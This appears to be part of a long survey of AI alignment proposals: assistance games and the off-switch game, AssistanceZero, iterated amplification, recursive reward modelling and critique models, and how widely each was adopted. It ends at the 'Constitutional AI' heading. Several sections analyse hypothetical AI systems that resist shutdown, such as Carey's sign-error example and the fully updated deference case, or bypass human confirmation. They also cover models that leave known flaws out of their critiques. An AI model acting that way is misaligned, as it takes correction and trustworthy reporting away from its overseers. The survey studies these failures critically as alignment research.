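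In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) added spoken or written instructions. "Pass me the key" is ambiguous in a room with several keys, but less so if the person is walking towards the red door. Their system, CLIPS, uses both the person's movements and their words to update the probability of each possible goal. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to say those words given each goal.

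In a grid world of doors and keys and in a simulated household, CLIPS identified people's goals much more accurately than a method that took instructions literally, one that watched only actions, or GPT-4V. CLIPS gives the human an easier way to communicate than the original assistance game, in which the robot had to infer everything from the human's actions.

### Philosophical objections

In the philosophy paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) accepted the theorem about deferring but questioned whether real AI systems would meet its conditions. The theorem requires a robot that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is often too slow to compute, so a sensible robot might doubt its own future reasoning and decline to learn more. A robot designed to give extra weight to worst cases could also avoid information that might mislead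 it.

Neth also objects that the robot may misunderstand the answer. He adapts an example from Russell in which an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 90% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 40.5.

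Asking is only half a point better than booking right away, so a small chance of mishearing eliminates the advantage. If Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability q and acts on what he thinks he heard, asking is worth 40.5 − 41q points. He does better to book without asking once q is above about 1.2%. A confident robot that occasionally mishears people therefore has the same reason to bypass them as one that thinks they are irrational.

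The objection is strongest when the robot is confident. If Rob's range were −40 to 60, asking would be worth 18 and booking 10, so asking would remain the better choice even with far more errors. Neth shows that uncertainty provides no guarantee, so it falls short of the "provably beneficial" AI that Russell wants, but he doesn't show that it is useless.

### Berkeley and its graduates

CHAI remains the centre of this research. Applying the same rule as for debate to these papers gives a mixed picture:

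| Work | Relevant ties | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Wängberg and colleagues (2017) | Linköping and Australian National University | Outside |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) | MIT, where Hadfield-Menell teaches | Mixed |
| Garber and colleagues (2024) | CHAI, with Russell as an author | Inside |
| Emmons and colleagues (2024) | CHAI and Carnegie Mellon, with Russell as an author | Inside |
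| Neth (2025) | Thanks the audience at a CHAI workshop | Outside |
| Benavoli and colleagues (2025) | Dublin and Lugano | Outside |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) | Princeton, but Fernández Fisac studied at Berkeley | Outside on paper |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) | Berkeley, with Russell as an author | Inside |

Benavoli's group is the clearest case of independent follow-up. Wängberg's group also counts, although one member, Tom Everitt, later co-wrote the recursive reward modelling proposal. All three papers without a visible institutional tie to Berkeley are about the off-switch game, which takes one page to describe and needs no computing budget, and outsiders have done much less with the full assistance game.

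Four of the five papers in Shallow Review's 2025 entry, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, have Dragan or Russell as an author, including AssistanceZero, an attempt to solve much larger games. The entry leaves out the papers from the same year by Neth and by Benavoli and colleagues, so it makes the field look more dependent on Berkeley than it is.

Assistance games spread partly through Berkeley graduates who took jobs elsewhere, as Hadfield-Menell did at MIT. Before Fernández Fisac moved to Princeton, he wrote about robots that interpret people's actions as teaching, with co-authors including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, so his 2026 paper continues a Berkeley project at another university. Zhi-Xuan's group was at the same university as Hadfield-Menell, but that alone doesn't show that he influenced their work.

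Graduates don't always keep working on assistance games after they leave. As lead author of a 2020 paper, Rohin Shah, then at Berkeley, argued that assistance games are better than methods that learn a reward first and act on it later. He then joined DeepMind, where he worked on the debate experiments of 2024.

Russell's writing reached people who had never worked with him. Neth took the hotel example from *Human Compatible*, Russell's popular 2019 book, and Benavoli and colleagues began with its three principles for beneficial machines. The third outside paper came out two years before the book. Russell also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used textbooks in the field, whose 2020 edition introduces assistance games. The textbook has probably made far more students aware of the idea than any research paper, but it is unknown how many went on to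 work on it.

University teaching has spread the off-switch game beyond Russell's books. In *The Off-Switch Problem*, a lecture at the University of Amsterdam, Nalisnick presented the game between an earlier account of corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction) and a later account of human control by Ryan Carey and Everitt.

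## Why have AI developers made little use of assistance games?

Assistance games have reached many people through textbooks and lectures, but no AI developer appears to have reported training a publicly available assistant as a player in one. That doesn't prove nobody has, because developers disclose only part of how they train their models, and a passing mention in a technical document would be easy to miss. Russell would have had good reason to mention such a product, but in *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024) he told other safety researchers that they were not ready to ask people to throw away ChatGPT or Gemini and buy an assistance-game system.

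Until recently, developers had little to adopt. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments as small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. It attributes this to two obstacles: planning while unsure of the goal takes an enormous amount of computing, and training needs a realistic model of how people respond to the machine. Researchers have found an exponentially faster planning method, but according to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac it is still too slow for a robot to use while working with someone. RLHF avoids both obstacles because it needs only people who can compare two outputs.

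### What proponents dislike about RLHF

RLHF can reward a convincing answer over a correct one when raters can't tell which is right. Raters also usually compare single replies, so RLHF gives little reward for expressing uncertainty about what the user wants. If a user asks for a script to delete old files but doesn't say how old, raters may well prefer a finished script to a question, even if the script deletes the wrong files.

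In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the user's actual goal is met by the end of the interaction, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the user, and a short question is worth asking if it prevents a bad mistake.

Russell also objects to the stage before RLHF, in which a language model learns to imitate human writing. He argues that a machine trained this way may pick up human goals and pursue them for itself.

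These arguments depend on the game already being set up correctly. Training requires a person or program to act as the user, and accurate information about what that user really wants. Most of the practical difficulty lies in providing these.

### Shah's reasons for working on something else

Shah, who once argued for assistance games at Berkeley, has since explained in online discussions why he doesn't work on them. His first reason is that the method relies on explicit probability distributions over very complicated reward functions. A robot can easily track a single number for how much a person likes paperclips, but nobody has good techniques for tracking everything a person might want from an essay or a business plan. Shah expected artificial general intelligence to arrive before such techniques did.

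His second reason is that the safety benefits of assistance games may not carry over to deep learning. Training finds a network that scores well, and that network then makes the decisions, so it would itself have to keep track of its uncertainty about what people want. But training checks only how the network behaves on the training examples. One network might ask before deleting a file because it is unsure of the user's wishes, and another because asking about deletions happened to earn reward. They would behave the same way until they met a situation that training hadn't covered.

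Shah still thinks assistance games describe the goal well. He separates what an AI system should do from how to make it do that, and sees assistance games as an answer to the first question. He has called them "math poetry" about what people want. Deep learning answers the second question, so it is compatible with assistance games, and Shah and several Berkeley colleagues have used it to solve small ones. He describes himself as mildly against further work on assistance games because he considers the second question more urgent. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, was harsher and thought, with moderate confidence, that they were mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning.

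The second reason also applies to RLHF and debate, which shape only a network's behaviour and guarantee nothing about its reasoning. It removes a supposed advantage of assistance games but does not make them worse than the alternatives, so the first reason better explains why developers chose RLHF.

### When the machine's model is wrong

The proofs that a machine will accept shutdown assume that its model of the person is accurate. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a single programming error could remove this guarantee.

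In his example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system calculate the −50 as +54. A system with this error prefers the risky action whatever the person tells it. The error therefore leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which reduces the average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

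An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to gain by carrying on. Although it is uncertain about what the person wants, it is certain of the formula that contains the error. If programmers hard-code the system to obey the switch, the person can get an average of 0.9, but only if the system can't avoid situations in which the switch works. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component instead of on the whole model being right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has a rival approach to alignment, supported his research.

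Wrong assumptions about people can have a similar effect. In the model used by *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot ignores even a person's first order if the order makes no sense under any of the preferences the robot considers possible. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a CIRL system respects shutdown requests. One is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown, though people sometimes will. Another is that the system knows what the person has observed.

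*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a dispute over whether it is a flaw or a benefit that an assistance game system may ignore a shutdown command from someone who makes mistakes. Shah accepts that assistance games might have narrow safety margins, but he doubts that a small error would cause a disaster, because a system would have to misread a great deal of evidence to conclude that people don't mind being murdered.

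### Fully updated deference

MIRI raised another objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A machine defers to people because they know something it doesn't, so it may stop deferring once it has learned all it can from them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this with a machine that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The machine rules out blue and considers the other two equally likely. Suppose that satisfying the right one is worth 100, and that whatever people would do without the machine is worth 70 by its own reckoning:

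| What the machine does next | Expected value to the machine |
|---|---|
| Picks red paperclips or yellow staples | 50 |
| Lets the programmer switch it off | 70 |
| Resists, finds out which one people want, then makes it | 100 |

The original argument for deference compares the first two options, and shutdown ranks higher. The third option ranks above both, but it is disastrous because people wanted none of these things, a possibility the machine's model left out.

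Shah replies that a machine that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to defer to them. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents dead, the parents don't help the toddler by obeying. People distrust a machine with a fixed goal because they expect the goal to be wrong, but an assistance-game machine would take great care to learn the right one. If it expected to act for a billion years, spending a thousand years to learn one more fact about human wishes would take only a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if there was more than a one-in-a-million chance that the fact would double the value of everything afterwards.

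This works only if the correct answer is among the possibilities the machine considers, as Shah acknowledges. The objection therefore depends on the same kind of error that Carey described, and Christiano thought it was a good argument against relying on uncertainty to avoid the hard parts of learning human values. That seems right, because an off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, which is when uncertainty gives the least protection.

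Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, also argued about assistance games. Russell maintained that a procedure for learning values is real progress, just as an algorithm for finding square roots is better than guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed, but he did not accept Russell's claim that the machine would let people switch it off.

One defender of assistance games wrote that almost none of the alignment researchers they knew found the approach promising, and that the most common reason they heard was fully updated deference. That objection concerns an AI that has learned everything it can about its users' preferences, so it probably mattered less to companies, whose assistants were nowhere near that point.

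### AssistanceZero

Critics said that nobody knew how to train a modern AI system to play an assistance game. Russell pointed out that some powerful systems, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, still used an old-fashioned search through possible moves. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley team that included Russell and Dragan, built on AlphaZero.

One test of assistance games used a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. On a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, a person builds a house from a blueprint, helped by an assistant that can't see the blueprint. Each correct change to a block earns one point and each incorrect change loses one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier research.

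Even the best version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built only 7% of the house. Most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant mostly learned to do nothing. The team tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, but this was no longer an assistance game, and they warned that such an assistant might benefit from stopping the person from building.

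AlphaZero plans by simulating future moves, which requires knowing what will happen next and how much it is worth. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains one neural network to do four jobs:

- suggest the assistant's next action
- estimate how well the rest of the game will go
- predict which type of block belongs in each position
- predict what the person will do next.

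The search uses the last two predictions in place of the missing facts. With the same simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

The simulated builder had to behave like a human one. Builders trained only to earn points were too good, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes when real people managed 25%, while those trained only to imitate people were too slow. The team got the best results by combining imitation with planning, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. This builder finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

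They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training copied the early stages of language-model training. One learned to predict a builder's actions. The other had extra training, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on recordings of a human expert helping.

| Assistant | Simulated builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rating from real people (out of 5) |
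|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2% | Not tested |
| SFT | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | Not tested | Not tested | 4.0 |

The ratings come from a study with sixteen participants. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times: alone, with each of two AI assistants, and with the human expert, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the rest of the row.

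The result shows that assistance games can work with far more goals than before, but not that they beat RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF baseline because raters would have had to judge single actions, and it's hard to say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up. The SFT assistant was also a weak baseline, because it learned from only about nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated builder.

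AssistanceZero partly answers Shah's first objection, because it maintains probabilities over a huge number of goals. It can do so because a house divides neatly into blocks, unlike most human wishes. His second objection still stands, because the assistant did just as well when the team turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly. Its good behaviour therefore didn't depend on explicit planning while it acted. Nobody knows whether the network was comparing possible goals or had only learned behaviour that works in Minecraft.

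### Assistance objectives for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how to apply the method to chatbots. Sending messages would replace placing blocks, and written task descriptions would replace the blueprints. One language model would simulate the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could check this instead, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

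Two of the originators have worked on language models more directly. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, describes a method that keeps a ranked list of possible goals in plain English. The method updates the list during the conversation, so the possible goals don't all have to be fixed in advance. The paper reports better results in grocery shopping, household robotics and coding than with methods that didn't track goals.

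In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers, Dragan and colleagues avoided guessing goals altogether. They trained a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about changes, so that it would leave important decisions to the user. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline, and users accepted a larger share of them.

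Other research has arrived at nearly the same game as Berkeley's, whether or not it started there. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant talks to a user whose requirements it can't see. Its reward for the whole conversation combines task success with a penalty for taking up the user's time. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) makes the connection explicit by discussing CIRL alongside CollabLLM, a method that rewards language models over several turns for finding out what a user wants.

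The simulated user remains a weak point. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that language models simulate people poorly because they are too predictable and cooperative. An assistant trained with such users may never learn to cope with someone vague or impatient. The choice of simulator seems to matter. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a small assistant against several simulated users. Every version improved on the original model, and those trained with the paper's own simulators did best on average.

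None of this shows that a developer has adopted assistance games, because anyone who wants a chatbot to handle long conversations will encounter hidden goals and multi-turn rewards, whether or not they have read Russell.

### Who deserves credit for RLHF?

Shah has suggested a more generous way to judge the Berkeley group. Russell argued that AI researchers should stop writing fixed reward functions by hand, and RLHF has since moved the field roughly in that direction. Shah credits CHAI with a lot of the early work on RLHF and thinks this reflects well on Russell. He also points out that ChatGPT and its competitors behave much like assistants, which he counts as a successful prediction, though he doubts that CIRL research did much to make them behave that way.

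The method in the 2017 RLHF paper became the standard way to train chatbots, but the paper is better classed as citing assistance games than as using them. It acknowledged its link to CIRL, but none of its six authors were among the four who had proposed assistance games. RLHF also omits the most distinctive parts of their proposal, since the person is a source of ratings instead of a second player, and nothing in the method keeps the model uncertain about its goal. Russell's group still deserves some credit for arguing early that machines should learn their objectives from people.

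## Why did iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling gain few outside followers?

To work on iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling, outsiders needed a way to split up hard tasks, people to do the splitting or judging, and several rounds of training. They could more easily test debate with two language models or study the off-switch game with pen and paper. The best-known experiments on amplification and recursive reward modelling came from OpenAI, where Christiano and Leike managed the researchers for a time, and none tested either proposal in full.

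### Amplification and distillation

Iterated amplification needs a person, a model and a question that the person can break into parts. One round works like this:

1. The person splits the question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions separately.
3. The person combines their answers into one. These first three steps are the amplification.
4. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly, without the person or the copies. This is the distillation.
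5. The new model replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

Christiano and colleagues describe someone comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. They might then divide the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person still has to decide how much each consideration matters, and the model is supposed to learn those value judgments along with the facts.

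The safety argument, as Nanda explains it, is that a system trained to copy a process is less likely to find surprising routes to a goal than one left to pursue the goal freely. Imitation normally limits a system to the ability of whoever it copies, but here the model copies a person who has help, and the help improves each round.

Suppose the person always consults four copies of the current model, and the first model perfectly imitates one unaided person. After one round, the new model imitates a person with four helpers. After two rounds, it imitates a person whose four helpers each had four helpers. After n rounds, the bottom layer of this imaginary tree of helpers contains 4ⁿ consultations, although the person never consults more than four copies at a time.

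| Rounds (n) | Consultations in the bottom layer (4ⁿ) | People's work in the whole tree | Chance that all of it is right, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 95% |
| 2 | 16 | 21 | 81% |
| 3 | 64 | 85 | 43% |
| 4 | 256 | 341 | 3% |

Ten rounds would give more than a million consultations in the bottom layer, so Christiano and colleagues say that, if all goes well, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team" of copies of the person.

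Iterated amplification depends on two assumptions. The first is that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement can be small and the coordination inefficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something better to learn from.

The second assumption is that errors don't compound. The last column of the table shows what happens if a single unnoticed mistake ruins the answer. A person might catch mistakes by noticing that two subanswers conflict, or by asking several copies of the model the same question. But copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that an answer is right.

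### The first experiment had no people in it

Christiano and colleagues tested the training cycle on five algorithmic tasks in 2018, using a hand-written program in place of a person. In one task, the model received a shuffle of 64 items and had to predict where an item would end up after up to 63 repeats. The program split a question about 32 shuffles into two successive questions about 16 shuffles each. The model could look up the result of a single shuffle, but it received no correct answers to the harder questions.

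Amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that split up questions. It needed so few because a second model learned to imitate the program and did most of the splitting.

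The result shows that the cycle can be stable, which was not obvious, since the model starts with random answers and learns from a system built out of itself. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it does not show whether people can split up real problems. Their program always split the questions correctly, and correct splitting is the step most in doubt for a problem like transit planning.

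### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a non-profit research group led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, set out to study an idea it called factored cognition, in which people solve a hard problem in small pieces and each person sees only a little of the whole.

By July 2018, Ought had run only informal trials, in which one person broke down the whole question using an app called Mosaic (Ought 2018). This made the test easier, because the person answering each small question still remembered the large one. Ought planned to run a trial with about five people within two months, with a manager handing out the pieces, to learn how much harder the work became when participants were truly isolated.

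A later experiment used short arguments about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought reported that participants exposed some of the arguments for false claims by finding a step implausible. But they often disagreed about which steps were valid, so the method was brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. This was discouraging, since amplification would need far larger trees.

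Ought's human experiments seem to have ended without a decisive result when Ought changed strategy. It moved on to forecasting tools and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. It came to describe itself as a "product-driven research lab" and argued that building products was one of the best ways to affect AI safety. It still did some work on factored cognition, publishing a primer on the subject and a tool called the Interactive Composition Explorer. By then, language models could do much of the work that it had once planned to give to people.

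Ought was a separate organisation, so its experiments formally counted as outside work, but it was close to Christiano, the program's main author. Pace's *Ought*, an index of forum posts about the group, lists a post by Christiano called *Ought: why it matters and ways to help*.

### Summarising books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was the most ambitious attempt to use task decomposition on a real problem. It is hard to judge a summary of a novel without reading the novel, which takes many hours. The OpenAI team therefore cut each book into sections and trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise them. The same model then summarised the summaries, and so on until one remained. To check a summary at any level, a person had to read only the section or shorter summaries it was made from.

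Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. But for the final test, Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 in full. The readers wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7.

Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

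Experiments in summarizing books cast doubt on both of amplification's assumptions. Summaries of whole books were rated lower than those from any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from one level to the next. Training on every level did no better than training on only the first few sections and the summary that combined them. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

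Splitting the text also removed context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A detail in a mystery novel may matter only because of something revealed 200 pages later, and a slow build-up of resentment may never be important enough in any one chapter to appear in its summary. Wu and colleagues suggested that a learned way of splitting might solve some of these problems, but probably not all.

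"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" describes its method as an instance of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and also as a form of recursive reward modelling. It left out the final distillation, so no single model learned to summarize a whole book in one step. Christiano and Leike, who helped originate the two proposals, both worked on the paper, so it isn't an example of outside adoption.

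### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling uses the same kind of ladder but puts the help in a different place. In amplification, copies of the model help a person produce an answer. Leike and colleagues proposed that AI assistants should help a person judge one:

1. A user trains a first agent with ordinary feedback, on tasks that the user can judge alone.
2. That agent helps the user judge a second agent, which does something harder.
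3. The second agent helps the user judge a third, and so on.

In one of their examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another agent checks whether the first ran the experiments properly and reported them accurately. Reviewing a paper is usually easier than writing one, so the user can train the reviewer first.

Recursive reward modelling works only if each helper's task is easier than the task it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it, though they thought an explanation would usually make the answer easier to check. The helpers must also check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether a paper's experiment was ethical, the next agent may learn to disregard ethics whenever this improves the rest of the paper.

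Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes by the next. They hoped to make the process correct itself, for example by training some agents to look for errors, and OpenAI later did roughly that.

### From recursion to critiques

By 2021 Leike was at OpenAI, where he continued to work on recursive reward modelling. The work focused on the first step, a model that writes criticisms to help people judge an answer.

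In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in short summaries. For example, one summary described a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique noted that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critiques helped just as much when someone had planted flaws in the summaries to mislead the evaluators.

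Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to fault. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between how well a model could detect a bad answer and how well it could explain the problem closed as models grew. Some models apparently had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. This is a problem for any program that relies on AI assistants, because detecting a flaw doesn't help the judge unless the assistant explains it.

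In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code and used data from ChatGPT's training. They paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell a useful critique from one that only sounded convincing.

CriticGPT found more of the hidden bugs than experienced contractors did, even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. For errors ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported many bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone and wrote more thorough reviews than contractors without it.

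The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem and a person checked, 24% of the answers deserved a much lower rating. A second contractor working without critiques marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had found fault, but the critic was clearly finding mistakes that people had missed.

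McAleese and colleagues assumed, without checking, that a model trained on the corrected ratings would write better code, though they warned that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own. They also called critiques "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling and said they didn't know when a second step would be useful. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it had begun building similar models into the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers. That would be the closest any part of these two programs has come to routine use, but it involves only one level of assistance and so isn't recursive.

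### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the recursive part in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They asked whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, and had no visible tie to any of the originators.

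They first gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some participants answered alone, others saw two earlier answers before choosing, and a third group saw two answers and two critiques. Accuracy rose at each level, but so did the amount of work behind each choice. A fairer comparison is with a vote among critiques that took a similar amount of effort overall:

| Exam | Answering alone | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
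|---|---|---|---|
| College English | 49.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| School Chinese | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Each exam had 64 questions, so each question is worth about 1.6 percentage points. The second level of criticism improved on the vote by zero to four points, or fewer than three questions. Reading other people's answers clearly helped, but the evidence that recursion helped is much weaker.

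Wen and colleagues then tested whether people could judge an AI system that was better than they were. On an English exam for specialists, participants alone scored 34%. They scored 59% after reading two answers by a small Qwen model and 67% after also reading two of its critiques, which were right 62% of the time. Adding a third level made participants less accurate in three of the four combinations of exam and model. The team had also removed every question that the model always got wrong, where people most need a way to catch its errors.

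Language models did worse than people at this. In most cases their critiques were no more accurate than their first answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to agree with a consensus and could barely tell a right answer from a wrong one. It chose correctly 98% of the time when both answers it was given were right, 56% when one was right and 1% when both were wrong.

The paper is work on critiques by outside researchers, but it's less clear that it counts as uptake of recursive reward modelling. Wen and colleagues cite that program but say their method is closer to debate, because it follows one line of criticism downwards and doesn't split a task into parts. They also cite another such project from the same year, Tang and colleagues' work on a "self-evolving critic" for scalable oversight.

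### The originators moved on

Both programs lost their main advocates. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where he instead studied how to get a model to report the information it has when nobody can check the report. Both of his co-authors had also left OpenAI.

Leike stayed with his program for longer. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024, shortly before the CriticGPT paper came out, and OpenAI disbanded the team he had led. The paper credits him for his vision and for work done at OpenAI. Debate's originators also moved to other employers, but Irving kept publishing about it and other groups were already testing it, whereas nobody did the same for iterated amplification.

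### Do the ideas survive in reasoning models?

Some people see iterated amplification in today's reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. On this view, writing out the steps is the amplification, because it gets better answers from the same model, and training the next model on those answers is the distillation.

The comparison is reasonable, but it better fits Expert Iteration, an older method published in 2017. In Expert Iteration, a program searches through possible moves in a game, a neural network learns to imitate the results of the search, and the improved network guides the next search. AlphaZero works in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues called iterated amplification very similar to Expert Iteration, but said the key difference is that iterated amplification has no external objective, such as winning the game. What counts as a good answer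 depends entirely on how the person splits the question and combines the replies.

By that test, the best-documented reasoning models are on the Expert Iteration side. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned largely from mathematics and coding problems that a program could mark, and such problems don't require scalable oversight. Some newer AI systems hand parts of a task to copies of themselves, which looks more like amplification, but a model rather than a person usually decides how to split the work.

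The name has also been used apart from Christiano's original proposal. In April 2025 Deep Cogito, a start-up in San Francisco, released open models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters and said it had trained them with iterated distillation and amplification. In its version, the model uses extra computation to reach better answers, then learns to produce them directly. The company called this an alignment strategy, but it published mostly scores on standard tests of ability and described no role for a person who splits up questions. Christiano had wanted to keep people in charge of what the model learned, whereas Deep Cogito presented the method as a way past the limits of human supervisors.

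### Abandoned or absorbed?

The 2023 graveyard list described amplification as having turned into critiques and recursive reward modelling, which suggests that the programs were absorbed rather than that they failed. Testing this requires a documented link between the earlier and later work, such as a shared author or an acknowledged debt, because two groups can arrive at similar designs separately.

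| Later work | Documented link | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | Christiano and Leike were authors | Splitting a task, with feedback at each level | A person choosing how to split it, and the final distillation |
| OpenAI's critique models | Leike was an author | AI help for human judges | Any second level |
| Recursive self-critiquing | Cites both founding papers | Several levels of judgment | Splitting a task into parts |
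| Deep Cogito's models | Uses the name | Repeated amplification and distillation | The person |
| Reasoning models | None established | Training on the results of extra computation | The person and, usually, separate copies |

The argument that later work absorbed these proposals is strongest for recursive reward modelling. The critique models derive directly from it and do what Leike intended the first assistants to do. But they were developed inside OpenAI under one of the people who proposed it, so they don't show that outsiders adopted it. For iterated amplification, few methods are documented as deriving from it, and the more widely used similar methods lack the feature that was supposed to make it safe. The field seems to have kept some components of the two proposals but dropped the programs as a whole.

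Outsiders had practical reasons to stay away. A proper test of amplification needs people who can split up difficult questions, a model good enough to help them, and enough rounds for the benefits or errors to build up. In 2018 the models were too weak, so experiments used a program instead of people and toy problems instead of real ones. By 2024 a single round of critiques was already useful, so nobody urgently needed a second. By contrast, researchers could get a publishable result on debate with one reading-comprehension dataset and an existing model.

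Some independent groups did use similar ideas. Wu and colleagues mention two, led by Rajani in 2019 and Perez in 2020, that answered questions using one step of splitting. These groups may not have taken the idea from the alignment proposals, since breaking a problem into parts is much older than AI safety research. None of the outside projects described here trained a model through repeated rounds in which people split the questions, though someone may have done so under another name, such as "task decomposition".

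## How did other named proposals fare?

Some of the five other proposals were taken up faster than the four main programs, and some more slowly. Google reported using a version of constitutional AI within about a year of its publication. Nearly four years seem to have passed before anyone built even a toy version of market making.

| Proposal | Published | Originators | Central idea |
|---|---|---|---|
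| Quantilizers | 2015 | Jessica Taylor at MIRI | Choose at random among the better actions, not the very best one |
| Impact measures | 2018–2019 | Victoria Krakovna and others at DeepMind, Alex Turner and others at universities | Charge an agent for its side effects |
| Market making | 2020 | Evan Hubinger at MIRI | Predict what a person would believe after hearing every argument |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 51 authors at Anthropic | Let an AI model judge harm, using written principles |
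| Weak-to-strong generalization | 2023 | 12 authors at OpenAI | Train a strong model on a weaker model's labels |

### Constitutional AI

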